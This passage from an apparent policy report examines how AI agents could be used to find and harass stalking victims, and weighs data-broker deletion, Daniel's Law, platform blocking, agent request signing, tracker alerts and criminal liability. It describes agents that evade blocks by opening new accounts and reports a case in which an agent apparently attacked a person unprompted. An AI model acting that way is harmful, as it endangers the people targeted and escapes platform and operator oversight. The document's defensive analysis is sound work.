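Removing Dana's record early in this chain protects her from more searches than removing it later. If the broker deletes her record, the sites that buy from it should eventually lose it too, whereas if only one site takes her page down, others can still publish the same data. EasyOptOuts, one of the removal services in the evaluation, contacts 134 brokers directly and counts 42 more that drop the data because they get it from the others. Early removal also works against agents that no provider controls, such as an open-weight model on Rob's own computer, because they can't open a page that no longer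 exists.

However, deletion doesn't remove copies that others already have. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), a notice from California's privacy regulator, warns that brokers' data, which can include home addresses, can reach developers of generative AI. If a model learned Dana's address in training, deleting the page would not remove the address from the model. This is probably a small risk for most private people, since GPT-4o got nothing right about the academics in Chen and colleagues' study without web access.

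| Restriction | Where it acts | Who has to act | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address confidentiality programme | Before the record exists | The victim applies, and government offices use a substitute address | Victims of abuse or stalking in most US states |
| Daniel's Law | Brokers and websites | The official, or someone acting for them, notifies each company | New Jersey judges, prosecutors, police and their families |
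| Delete Act | Registered brokers | The resident makes one request, and every broker processes it | Californians |
| Opt-out or paid removal | One site at a time | The person or a paid service contacts each site | Anyone, if the site cooperates |
| Removal from search results | Search engine | The person asks the search company | Depends on the company and country |

### Opting out one site at a time

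Consumer Reports recruited 32 volunteers in New York and California. Its researchers signed each of 28 volunteers up for one of seven paid removal services and filed removal requests by hand for the other four. They checked 13 popular people-search sites for the volunteers' information after a week, a month and four months.

| Who made the requests | Price per year | Profiles gone within four months |
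|---|---|---|
| Researchers, by hand | Free | 70% |
| Optery | $249 | 68% |
| EasyOptOuts | $19.99 | 65% |
| IDX | $139.92 | 40% |
| Kanary | $179.88 | 34% |
| DeleteMe | $129 | 27% |
| ReputationDefender | $99 | 6% |
| Confidently | $120 | 4% |

The paid services together removed 117 of 332 profiles (35 per cent). Price was a poor guide to quality, since one of the two best services was also the cheapest.

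Each service had only four volunteers, so small differences between services mean little. The researchers gave the services only basic details and didn't answer their follow-up questions, which a worried customer might have answered. Optery has called the study poorly designed and its conclusions misleading, even though it came first among the paid services. Optery has an interest in the results because it sells removals, but the small groups give its criticism some basis.

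For a stalking victim, the number of profiles left matters more than the share removed. The volunteers who used paid services began with about 12 profiles each and ended with about eight. Those whose requests the researchers filed by hand ended with three or four. If a person has n profiles and each request independently succeeds with probability r, the chance that none is left is

rⁿ.

If someone has 12 profiles and each removal has a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of removing all 12 is about 1 per cent. At 95 per cent, it rises to 54 per cent. These estimates are rough, because sites that share a supplier may lose a record together and some profiles contain only an old address. Someone searching by hand might give up after two or three sites, while an agent could check all 13 in minutes, so partial removal probably protects people less against agents than against human searchers.

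The researchers chose the two states partly to see whether California's privacy law, which requires brokers to respond to opt-outs, made removal easier. The law didn't seem to help, since about 36 per cent of the Californians' profiles disappeared, compared with 43 per cent of the New Yorkers'. The sample is too small to suggest that the law made removal harder, but a right to ask each company separately for removal evidently didn't achieve much.

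A later study, *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), found a somewhat higher removal rate. It gave 71 people, mostly students, a month's subscription to one of four services. The services reported removing an average of 48 per cent of each person's records, ranging from 23 per cent for the worst service to 77 per cent for the best. But when 25 participants reviewed the records their services had found, they recognised only 41 per cent as their own. Another 31 per cent were about somebody else, and they couldn't tell with the rest. A customer who sees a long list of successful removals may therefore be looking partly at other people's records while her own stay online.

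Removed records can also come back when a broker receives a fresh copy. Consumer Reports didn't recheck profiles after they disappeared. One of its researchers later wrote on a discussion forum that profiles do reappear, but that the ones they had watched mostly stayed deleted during the test. In earlier research that He and colleagues cite, people who had tried to remove themselves compared the work to whack-a-mole.

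### One request to every broker

California's Delete Act replaces hundreds of separate deletion requests to data brokers with one. Some brokers had made the separate requests hard to file. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026) mentions reporters who found 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code that kept them out of Google's results.

A resident now enters her details on a state website called DROP, which hashes them, or turns them into scrambled text. The same input always produces the same hash, so a broker can hash its own records and look for matches without receiving anyone's details in readable form. A different spelling produces a completely different hash, so brokers have to standardise their records first, and it helps if residents also enter old names and email addresses. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), a broker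 that finds a match must delete the person's information, subject to exemptions, and keep it deleted if it collects the data again. That last duty should help against an agent that repeats its search every day, because it is meant to stop deleted information from reappearing.

Brokers had to begin processing requests on 1 August 2026. They must collect new requests at least every 45 days and act on them within 90 days, according to JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. A woman who has just fled may not be able to wait that long. When Consumer Reports' researchers filed requests by hand, every successful removal came within a week, so also contacting the largest sites herself could get her information removed sooner.

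By late November, more than 600,000 Californians had used DROP, with an average of over 200 deletions each, according to the regulator. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a privacy company's blog, explains why the deletion count is hard to interpret. Brokers report their own deletions, and independent audits don't begin until 2028. A broker can also correctly report a record as deleted while keeping exempt data, backup copies and anything the person gave it directly.

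The most serious gap for stalking victims may be the exemption for public records. Brokers don't have to delete information that the government makes public, according to JD Supra. If a site got Dana's address from her deed, it might be able to keep the address and mark her record "exempted". CalPrivacy has not published how often brokers give that answer. No one seems to have repeated the Consumer Reports test since August, so it isn't clear how many home addresses have disappeared from people-search sites.

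Brokers that never register don't receive the requests. A study by He and colleagues found that 72 per cent of the brokers covered by removal services appeared in none of the four state registries that existed in 2024. California can fine brokers $200 a day for false registration details, and Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports a $36,400 fine for one that failed to register on time. New Jersey has a new broker law, but regulators have put off registration until spring, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

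### Protection for officials

New Jersey passed Daniel's Law in 2020, after Judge Esther Salas's son was killed. The law lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their immediate families tell a company to stop disclosing their home address or unpublished phone number. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2026), a company that doesn't comply within ten business days owes at least $1,000 per violation.

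Atlas, which helps officials send the notices, has taken over the claims of more than 19,000 people, so a broker that ignored one notice from each could owe $19 million. Several police and correctional officers are also suing. At least two allege that people who stalked or threatened them found their addresses on data broker sites.

The companies argue that the law violates the First Amendment because it punishes them for publishing certain truthful information. In 2024 a federal judge upheld it by interpreting it to require negligence, and said that liability without fault would probably be unconstitutional. In August 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that the law requires no fault for ordinary damages, and left the constitutional question to the Third Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. First Amendment experts quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's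 Law, Experts Say* think the ruling probably doomed the law. Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal* reports that in September the Third Circuit refused to pause the lawsuits while it considered the challenge.

New Jersey could probably fix part of the problem by restoring the "reasonable person" test that its legislature removed from the damages provision in 2022. That might answer the objection about fault, but not the broader one about restricting speech by its content. On the broader objection, EPIC (2025) urged the Third Circuit to recognise that not all data protection laws are unconstitutional.

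Another appeals court has already struck down West Virginia's version, in October 2026. That law was easier to challenge because officials could sue without first asking a company to remove anything. Troutman Pepper Locke's *West Virginia’s Daniel’s Law Held Facially Unconstitutional* (2025), a law firm's summary of the lower court's decision, adds that the law required no proof of what the company knew, so a site could owe damages for an address it didn't know was a judge's. More than a dozen other states have similar laws, according to Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure of public officials’ personal*, and the judges described West Virginia's as notably different from them. Those laws could also be struck down, but some may well survive.

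Even if these laws all survive, they won't help Dana, who isn't an official. It's fair to protect judges and police officers, since they attract many hostile strangers. But most stalking victims aren't officials, and many have more to fear from a former partner than a judge does from a typical litigant. A law open to every victim with a protection order would be fairer, though it would miss the many who never go to court.

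### Keeping the address out of the records

Address confidentiality programmes act earliest, before a victim's address enters public records. Washington State started the first in 1991, and most US states now have one for victims of domestic abuse, stalking and similar crimes. The state gives a participant a substitute address, usually a post office box, and forwards her mail. State and local offices accept the substitute on documents such as driving licences and voter registrations, so brokers can't copy her real address from those records.

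The programmes can't erase an address that brokers already have, so they work best for someone who has just moved or is about to. They also depend on everyone who learns the new address keeping it secret. Private companies often don't have to accept the substitute address, and if a victim opens even one delivery account or loyalty card in her real name, brokers could get her new address and sell it. If she shares custody of her children, school or court papers may reveal it to their father. Any such slip would be more dangerous if a stalker had an agent searching for her address every day.

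In principle, these programmes should protect victims better than deletion, because they don't depend on finding and removing copies of a victim's information. But no published study seems to compare how often pursuers find participants with how often they find similar victims outside the programmes. Such a study would be difficult, because the women who enrol are probably in more danger to begin with.

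### Removing search results

Google lets people ask it to remove results that show their home address, phone number or email address. Since 2014, people in the European Union have had a broader right to have search engines remove certain results for searches on their name. In both cases the page itself stays online.

Removing search results could still slow an agent down considerably. In Wen and Li's tests, the agents failed mostly because they never found a page about the person. But an agent can use another search engine or go straight to a people-search site. The European right to removal also applies only to searches on the person's name, so a search for Dana's profession and town could still bring up the same page. Removing results is worth the few minutes it takes, particularly when a site refuses to delete the page, but it protects less than deletion does.

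### From a face to a name

Face search lets someone search for a person using only a photograph. The search company collects photos from the web and uses a neural network to convert each face into a list of numbers, called a template. Two photos of the same person should produce similar templates. When a user uploads a picture, the software computes its template, finds the closest ones in the database and returns links to the pages where those photos appeared, and the user gets the name from those pages. If a stranger photographed Dana at the race and the search matched his photo to her running club's pictures, he would learn her name from the captions.

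A face search can return many wrong matches. If a database contained a billion faces and the software wrongly matched one pair in a million, a single search would return about 1,000 strangers. Real systems rank their results and show only the closest, but lookalikes still appear, and a pursuer may mistake one for the person they are looking for.

European data protection law generally forbids companies from using face templates to identify people without explicit consent or another narrow justification. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches mainly to police, €30.5 million. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. Clearview disputes that European rules apply to it. A company that offers face search to the public can also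 operate from a country where fines are hard to collect.

Illinois has the strongest law in the United States on collecting face data. Companies need written consent before they collect a person's face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A lawsuit under this law led Clearview to agree in 2022 to stop selling access to its database to most private companies and individuals nationwide, which closed a major database to ordinary stalkers. Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce, and there is no general federal law on face search.

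The largest technology companies have mostly chosen not to offer tools that identify people from photos. Google's then chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that the company had built face recognition technology and decided not to release it. When OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to interpret images in 2023, it reported that the model refused more than 98 per cent of requests to identify people from photos. But these refusals limit only the model's own recognition of faces. Separate face search engines can match photos without it, and several are open to anyone who pays.

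Some of these engines let people opt out, usually by submitting a photo of themselves, which someone who doesn't trust the company may be reluctant to do. Nobody seems to have tested how well these opt-outs work. So far, the law has clearly limited what one large company can sell, but the public can still use face search.

### Who else needs the records

Public records have legitimate uses. Process servers, journalists and victims may need to find an address, and tenants use the records to find out who owns their building. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP) opposed West Virginia's law partly because it had no exemption for news reporting (RCFP, *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation*, 2026).

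Most of these uses don't require a website where people can buy anyone's address by searching for their name. A tenant can look up one building at the county office without the county selling its whole register to brokers. In 1989 the US Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of records scattered among courthouses and police stations. But that obscurity depends on searches taking effort, and agents reduce it. If every county puts its records on a searchable website, an agent could check dozens of them without a broker.

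Governments can also limit access by purpose. Congress did this for driving records in 1994, a few years after an obsessed fan killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer. He had used a private investigator to get her address from California's motor vehicle records. The law stops state motor vehicle departments from giving out personal details except for listed purposes, such as court proceedings and insurance. Licensed investigators can still get records for those purposes, so a stalker might find one willing to lie. But an AI agent can't simply look up a driver's address, and courts and insurers have carried on their work. Property records would be harder to restrict because buyers and lenders need to know who owns what, but a county could keep the deed public and remove owners' names from its online search.

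### Could an agent do the removing?

The abilities that help a pursuer could also help a victim. An agent could search for Dana's name, list the pages that show her address, fill in each site's removal form and check again every week. Dana has an advantage over a stranger because she knows all her old addresses and can tell at once whether a record is hers.

In a test by Chen and colleagues, volunteers confirmed most of what an AI agent found about them, so a similar agent could probably give Dana a useful list of what is exposed. Existing services automate part of the removal process, with the mixed results described above. No published study appears to have had an AI agent file removal requests for stalking victims and then checked which records disappeared.

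Such an agent would face obstacles that better models wouldn't entirely remove. Consumer Reports found that some sites require a driving licence number or access to an old email account, and others use misleading designs that seem intended to sell subscriptions. To file the requests, the agent would also need the details Dana wants to hide. If her former partner could get into her account, he would find her new address in the agent's notes, so she would first have to make sure nobody else could sign in.

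## What can the platforms where the harassment arrives do?

A platform can limit a harasser's messages even when he runs his own agent at home. But many of its protections work because getting round them is tedious, and an agent can do that tedious work for him. Protections should work better when getting round them requires something a harasser has in limited supply, such as phone numbers.

There is little public evidence on how well these measures work. Grüning and Katsaros (2026) point out in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* that platforms mostly rely on private testing. When they do publish results, it is usually in a blog post or an interview that gives few details of the experiment.

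### When a stranger writes

Many platforms put a stranger's first message in a separate folder of requests, where the recipient can accept or delete it. Since 2023, Instagram has let a stranger send only one such message, without pictures, until the recipient accepts. The most that can reach Dana this way is

messages delivered = accounts used × messages allowed per account.

If each account can send her only one message, Rob needs 50 accounts to send 50. Opening them by hand might take several evenings. James Florence ran 62 accounts, so that much work doesn't stop the most determined harassers, but it has presumably stopped many others. An agent that could open accounts by itself would remove most of the work.

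A limit counted by recipient would be harder to evade. Dana might choose to receive no more than three requests from strangers a day, however many accounts they came from. This would also be easier to build than an AI provider's per-target limit, because a platform can identify the recipient of each message. A harasser could still use up Dana's three requests every morning and keep out a recruiter or an old friend, so it would be better for the platform to hold the extra messages than to delete them. Good public trials of either kind of limit are hard to find.

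### Blocking one account at a time

Blocking is the most common response to abuse on social media. *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) reports a survey of 116 victims, of whom 73 had blocked the abuser, 45 had unfollowed them and 44 had muted them. Some people who had suffered serious abuse worried that abusers could easily open fake accounts. In *Enabling Developers, Protecting Users* (2024), a study of harassment in virtual reality, one person thought blocking would be "in vain" if the harasser made another profile.

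Most of the disabled people interviewed for *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), by contrast, felt that blocking resolved hateful interactions, though a few feared that a harasser with a large following would show off the block and set his followers on them. These findings are compatible because a stalker has a reason to open a new account after being blocked, while someone who insults a stranger in passing has little reason to do so.

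An agent undermines both blocking and message requests because its operator can switch to another account with so little effort. How much difference this makes is unknown, since these studies report what users thought of blocking and don't count unwanted messages before and after a block. Platforms could find out by measuring how often a blocked person reaches the same user again from another account.

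### Filters and second thoughts

A filter scores the text of a message or post and hides it if the score is too high. Grüning and Katsaros tested two filters on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, in randomised trials with 100,000 users each. The first, tested in 2022, hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would remove it. It cut views of offensive comments by just 12 per cent, probably because many people had read them before anyone complained. The second, tested from November 2023, scored posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them, and it cut views of offensive posts by 95 per cent.

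Neither filter significantly changed how often people visited the site, how much they posted, or how many offensive posts they wrote. The 95 per cent matters more to Dana, because she mainly wants to avoid reading the messages. But both trials covered posts and comments visible to many neighbours, so they can't show how well a filter would catch private messages aimed at one person.

Filters also miss polite messages, such as Rob's email about the new job. Filtering works partly because people get tired of rewording blocked messages, and an agent won't. Filters can also hide a threat that the victim needs to know about, so she should be able to keep the hidden messages and have a friend check them. Many people would like that kind of control. *Take the Power Back* (2026) cites a survey of 984 US adults, which found that they preferred tools they could set themselves over decisions made by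 the platform.

Some platforms try to change people's minds before they post. Grüning and Katsaros describe a large randomised trial on Twitter in which a prompt asked people to reconsider replies that software had flagged as offensive. People who got the prompts posted about 6 per cent fewer offensive tweets than the control group, and the effect carried over to later tweets. On Nextdoor, showing people a single screen of guidelines when they joined a community reduced the number of comments that other members reported.

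These measures work only if a person stops to think. An agent has no anger to calm, and its operator may never see the prompt. Agents probably weaken these measures more than any others a platform can take, and the measures had only a small effect even on people.

### New accounts and linked accounts

A platform can make a new user wait before writing to strangers, or ask for a phone number. Waiting helps with an angry person, who may have calmed down by the next day, but it doesn't hinder an agent. Asking for a phone number works better against agents because an agent can't create one, and its operator has to pay for each extra number.

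Nextdoor goes further and has members join with their real name and home address. This makes it much harder to open a second account, but a woman hiding from her former husband could hardly use such a site safely. Even with this policy, Nextdoor had enough offensive posts to need a filter.

Platforms also try to detect when several accounts belong to one person by comparing devices, connections, contact details and behaviour. When a user blocks an account, Instagram offers to block the same person's other accounts too, including any opened later. In 2022 it predicted that users would have to block about 4 million fewer accounts a week as a result. This is the company's own forecast, and it doesn't show how many linked accounts the software misses.

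Platforms can link accounts to one person because people reuse the same phone and keep the same habits. An agent running on Rob's laptop may leave some of the same traces as Rob, but writing style becomes weaker evidence when software writes the messages. Platforms can also easily link the wrong accounts. Twenty women in a refuge may share one internet connection, and a platform that took them for one person could ban them all. When a link is weak, the platform should therefore ask for more proof instead of banning the accounts.

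Some of the victims in the 2025 study were troubled that platforms told them nothing about an abuser's other accounts. A platform that named those accounts would sometimes name the wrong person's, which might lead an angry victim or her brother to go after a stranger. The platform could avoid that risk by blocking the suspected accounts for her without listing them.

### Reporting and removal

Of the 116 victims in the same survey, 65 had reported abuse to the platform. Platforms' responses vary and are poorly documented. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found in 2022 that Instagram had failed to act on nine in ten reports of abusive direct messages sent to five well-known women. The sample is small and unusual, and the group campaigns for stricter rules, but platforms seldom publish data that would allow a better estimate.

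Removing comments does seem to influence what people post later. Grüning and Katsaros summarise a study of Facebook by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, who used the scores by which software decided whether to hide or remove a comment. People who were notified that their comment had been removed became less likely to post similar ones. Hiding a comment had no significant effect. The notice may explain the difference, since people can't respond to a penalty they don't know about. If an agent runs the account, the notice may reach only the agent and not the person using it.

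Reporting also works only if abuse arrives slowly enough for the victim to report it and for somebody to read the reports. An agent could produce messages faster than Dana could fill in forms, and a form that covers one message at a time hides the pattern anyway. A form that let her list several accounts and dates in a single complaint would work better.

### Should agents have to identify themselves?

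People who propose that agents identify themselves may mean that an agent should disclose that it is software, or that someone should be able to trace it to its operator. Shambaugh already knew that an agent had attacked him, so disclosure would not have helped him. He describes such harassment as "hard to trace", and a way to trace the agent to its anonymous operator might have helped.

The most developed technical proposal is for agents to sign their web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the method in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The company behind an agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request to a website with the secret key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key, checks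 the signature, and can then limit or block all traffic signed under that address.

A valid signature proves only that somebody with the secret key signed the request. Meunier and Major say explicitly that it doesn't establish who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless. A signature could still help Dana if Rob used a large provider's agent to leave comments on her running club's site. The club could see which provider to complain to, and the provider could look for the account responsible, though the draft doesn't require it to.

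The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on agents' identity in February 2026. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). A concept paper from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed linking agents to the people they act for and recording what each agent does.

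This work won't help harassment victims soon. Booth and colleagues limit the first stage to agents inside businesses and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. A platform would have to treat Rob's agent as one of these external agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE's page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as soliciting comments.

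Consumer agents are also harder to identify than business ones. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on the comments, acknowledges that services may struggle to tell an agent from a human, especially when the user has given the agent a password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that the agent's actions then look the same as the person's in every log. Dana can block Rob's account if his agent uses it to message her, so this matters less to her than to a bank. Accounts opened under false names are a bigger problem for her.

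### If harassers won't register

Meunier and Major accept the objection that a malicious operator will not sign requests. Their protocol "targets honest clients", and an agent can abandon one identity and set up another. They also insist that a platform can infer nothing about the sender of an unsigned request, who may well be a person.

Signing could still help because providers can do it without the harasser's cooperation. If the makers of ordinary consumer products, which most of the known pursuers used, signed requests by default, platforms could trace a pursuer's agent to its provider unless he switched to a tool that didn't sign. Some pursuers would switch, but those who see nothing wrong in what they are doing would have no reason to. Signing would not help against an agent built to avoid it.

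The other objection is that traceability endangers anonymous speech. Requiring every account to lead back to a named person would expose dissidents and abuse victims as well as harassers. People could also obtain the names by fraud, for example with forged court documents like those in the Chinese campaign that OpenAI described. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one individual would expose personal information and make that person easy to track.

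However, the message doesn't have to include the operator's name. A signature can identify just the provider, which already has the customer's account details and could release them only under a court order. People who type their own messages would not need to sign anything. This seems a fair compromise for agents that a company hosts. It would be much harder to justify for agents that people run themselves, because a platform could enforce it only by making everyone prove that they were human. A great many people would lose their anonymity, and the most determined harassers would probably still find a way around the requirement.

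### How phones came to warn about hidden trackers

Rival companies have agreed on a warning for people who are being followed with tracking tags, small devices made for finding lost keys and bags. A tag broadcasts an identifier by Bluetooth, nearby phones report where they detected it, and the owner sees the location in an app. A stalker can hide a tag in a victim's car. *I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!* (2023) cites tests in which tags in populated areas relayed their location within an hour 98 per cent of the time.

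At first, each company warned people only about its own tags, so a stalker could use an Apple AirTag to follow someone with a Samsung phone. Apple and Google proposed a joint solution in May 2023 and launched it a year later, according to The Hacker News' *Apple and Google Launch Cross-Platform Feature to Detect Unwanted Bluetooth Tracking Devices* (2024). A phone now warns its user when an unknown tag keeps moving with them, whichever company's system it uses. MacDailyNews' *Apple and Google deliver support for unwanted tracking alerts* (2024) reports that the alerts work on iPhones with iOS 17.5 and Android phones from version 6.0.

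The tags also have to be detectable, so engineers at the two companies wrote a specification for manufacturers. *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* (Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues, 2026) updated it in June. It probably helped that Apple's and Google's software runs on nearly all smartphones, so a deal between two companies could protect most victims. A formal standard is taking longer. The page for the IETF working group responsible, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)*, listed two of its three drafts as expired this spring.

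Mishra, Noubir and colleagues (2026) tested the alerts in *AirCatch* by carrying tags around with an iPad, a Google Pixel phone and AirGuard, an independent detection app. Alerts took at least 30 minutes and sometimes more than an hour. Neither Apple's nor Google's built-in alerts detected Samsung or Tile tags, and the Pixel missed some tags that other manufacturers had made for Apple's network. AirGuard was faster and covered more brands. The iPad ran software from before the joint launch, so its misses are weak evidence about Apple's current alerts, but the Pixel's software was recent.

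Tags that the researchers had modified to keep changing their identifiers could delay or evade the alerts. Mishra and colleagues therefore built a detector that recognises small quirks in a tag's radio signal, which stay the same when the identifier changes. The detector needs a receiver that costs about $10. In about seven and a half hours of recordings from commutes and an airport, it flagged the modified trackers without a false alarm.

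### What a warning about repeated contact would need

A harasser who keeps opening new accounts is like a tracking tag that keeps changing its identifier. A useful warning would have to rely on something he can't change, and the most obvious candidate is the person he is writing to.

| What the warning needs | Hidden trackers | Repeated automated contact |
|---|---|---|
| A device or service that can detect all of it | The victim's phone picks up any tag nearby | Each platform has only its own messages, though the victim's phone shows notifications from most of them |
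| A sign that it isn't chance | The same tag keeps moving with her | New accounts keep writing soon after she blocks others |
| Something she can do | Find the tag and disable it | Block the accounts together and save a dated record for the police |
| Agreement between companies | Apple, Google and the tag makers | Phone makers, and probably many platforms and email hosts |

Counting messages would not be enough, because many campaigns are small. The timing of messages after a block could reveal some of them. Suppose that strangers write to Dana about twice a week, at random. The chance that at least one will write in the day after she blocks somebody is

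1 − e^(−2/7),

or about 25 per cent, so a single message of this kind means very little. But the chance that it will happen after each of five separate blocks is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. A warning could follow the fifth.

Real messages come in bursts, for example when Dana is selling a sofa, so false alarms would be more common than this suggests. The warning would miss a pursuer who wrote rarely. It also couldn't show that software was involved, but that may not matter, because Dana needs the same protection whether Rob opened the accounts himself or had an agent do it.

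Her phone could make the comparison without sending anything to a central database of who writes to whom. Platforms would still have to label first messages and blocks in a format the phone could read, and they have less reason to agree than Apple and Google had. Researchers could first try the idea with volunteers who let an app record when strangers write to them and when they block someone. The trial would show how often the warning goes off when no one is being harassed.

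## Who is liable when an agent does the harassing?

A person who orders an agent to harass someone is probably as liable as if they had written every message themselves. If they gave only a vague instruction, liability depends on the country. If the agent attacked somebody on its own, there may be nobody to convict. These offences depend on what a person intended, knew or should have known, and software has no state of mind. Companies that supply agents are harder to convict than their users, although a British law that took effect in June 2026 removed one obstacle.

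### What prosecutors must prove

Stalking and harassment laws generally require a course of conduct, a guilty state of mind and an effect on the victim. The table compares the US federal stalking statute (section 2261A of GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), the UK's *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* as it applies in England and Wales, and the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women. The federal column covers the part of the statute on online contact, not the separate part on stalkers who cross state lines.

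| | US federal law | England and Wales | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | At least two acts, using the internet, mail or another interstate channel | Conduct on at least two occasions | Repeated or continuous surveillance or threats |
| State of mind | Intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate, or to watch someone for one of those purposes | Knew, or ought to have known, that it was harassment | Intentional conduct |
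| Effect | Reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or substantial distress, whether actual, attempted or to be expected | Harassment, which includes alarm or distress; the gravest stalking offence requires fear of violence or serious disruption of daily life | Likely serious harm (surveillance) or likely serious fear for safety (threats) |

The two acts in the federal definition must also show "a continuity of purpose", according to the text on FindLaw.

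The English test is the easiest to satisfy. A person "ought to know" that he is harassing someone if a reasonable person with the same information would think so. Rob couldn't escape conviction by saying he meant the flowers kindly, because he knew Dana had told him to leave her alone. A federal prosecutor would have to prove that he meant to harass or intimidate her, though a jury could infer that from how he ignored her refusal.

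EU countries other than Denmark must write the directive's minimum rules into their own law by June 2027. Rob's friendly emails are neither threats nor surveillance, so a country could meet that minimum without making them an offence, though many countries have wider stalking laws. An agent that checked Dana's posts every morning might count as surveillance. But the directive's preamble lists media monitoring and open-source intelligence among the possible legitimate reasons for watching people, so it is unclear how courts will treat public posts. The directive also covers doxing, but only when the purpose is to incite others to harm the victim.

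### Threats and the First Amendment

American prosecutors face another difficulty when a case rests on threats. For years Billy Counterman sent a woman hundreds of Facebook messages, telling her in some that he was watching her. According to TeachPrivacy, he opened a new account whenever she blocked him. Colorado convicted him of stalking without considering whether he understood that his messages were threatening.

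In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that Colorado had violated the First Amendment by convicting a man over his messages without showing recklessness, meaning that he "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that they would come across as threatening violence. The Court set aside the judgment and sent the case back to Colorado, according to LegiSource's *U.S. Supreme Court Extends First Amendment Rights While Limiting Colorado Law* (2024). To avoid deterring lawful speech, the justices accepted that this standard would make some threats harder to prosecute, as UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* explains.

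A test like the English "ought to know" is therefore not enough for an American prosecution based on threats. Recklessness is also hard to prove when an agent wrote the threat. If Rob never read it, the prosecutor would have to show that he knew his agent might threaten Dana and let it continue anyway. The ruling probably matters less when the case rests on repeated unwanted contact, whatever the messages said.

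### When the operator gives the order

If Rob tells his agent to message Dana every day from new accounts until she answers, a court would very likely treat the agent as his tool, like a phone that redials automatically. His instruction would also be unusually good evidence of intent, since most stalkers don't write down their plans.

Rob's lawyer seems unlikely to succeed in arguing that typing one sentence is a single act rather than a course of conduct, because Rob set out to cause all the messages and they all serve his purpose. James Florence pleaded guilty to cyberstalking even though his chatbots talked to strangers without him. Because he pleaded guilty, no court had to decide who was responsible for each conversation.

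### When he gives a vague instruction and stops watching

Now suppose Rob tells his agent "find out how she's doing and get her talking to me again" and doesn't check on it for a month. The agent writes to Dana 40 times, contacts her sister, and opens a new account each time Dana blocks it.

A charge under the federal statute could easily fail for lack of intent, because even recklessness is not enough. A jury might infer that Rob intended to harass her if he had read the agent's reports and let it continue. If he hadn't read them, the main evidence of his intent would be an instruction that sounds almost friendly.

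An English court would ask whether a reasonable person with Rob's information would have thought the conduct was harassment. Rob knew that Dana wanted no contact and asked the agent for contact anyway, so he would probably be guilty. His defence would be stronger if he had asked only for news of her and the agent had started writing to her on its own. The test is weaker against an operator who never opens the agent's log, because he has less information for a court to hold against him. Courts can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they need evidence that the operator suspected something.

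A warning would make Rob's knowledge and intent easier to prove. Once the police or a lawyer has told him what his agent is doing, he can no longer claim ignorance, and leaving it running becomes evidence of intent.

### When nobody asked for it

If MJ Rathbun's operator is telling the truth, nobody intended the attack on Scott Shambaugh. The agent can't be a defendant because the law does not treat it as a person. English law also can't easily make someone else liable for what the agent did. McGlynn and colleagues explain that courts sometimes hold an employer responsible for an employee's crime, but for these offences someone must first have had a guilty mind.

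The operator could still become guilty if they learned of the attack and let it continue. Even then, Shambaugh's case would be hard to prosecute as stalking because the attack was so brief. In England, the small number of posts might matter less, since a single publication on a prominent website can count as a course of conduct.

A civil claim may be easier. The English statute lets victims sue for anxiety and financial loss. The Court of Appeal found that British Gas could be liable for harassment after it sent a former customer a series of threatening letters, apparently because of a computer fault. A victim could cite this precedent to argue that someone who sets up an agent and ignores complaints about it is in a similar position. Shambaugh might also have a claim for defamation, for which one false and damaging post can be enough.

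A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

### Could the provider be guilty of a crime?

The provider could be guilty of assisting Rob's offence. Under the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Jogee*, the prosecution must prove that the helper intended to assist or encourage the crime and knew its essential elements. It does not have to prove that Rob would have stopped without the help.

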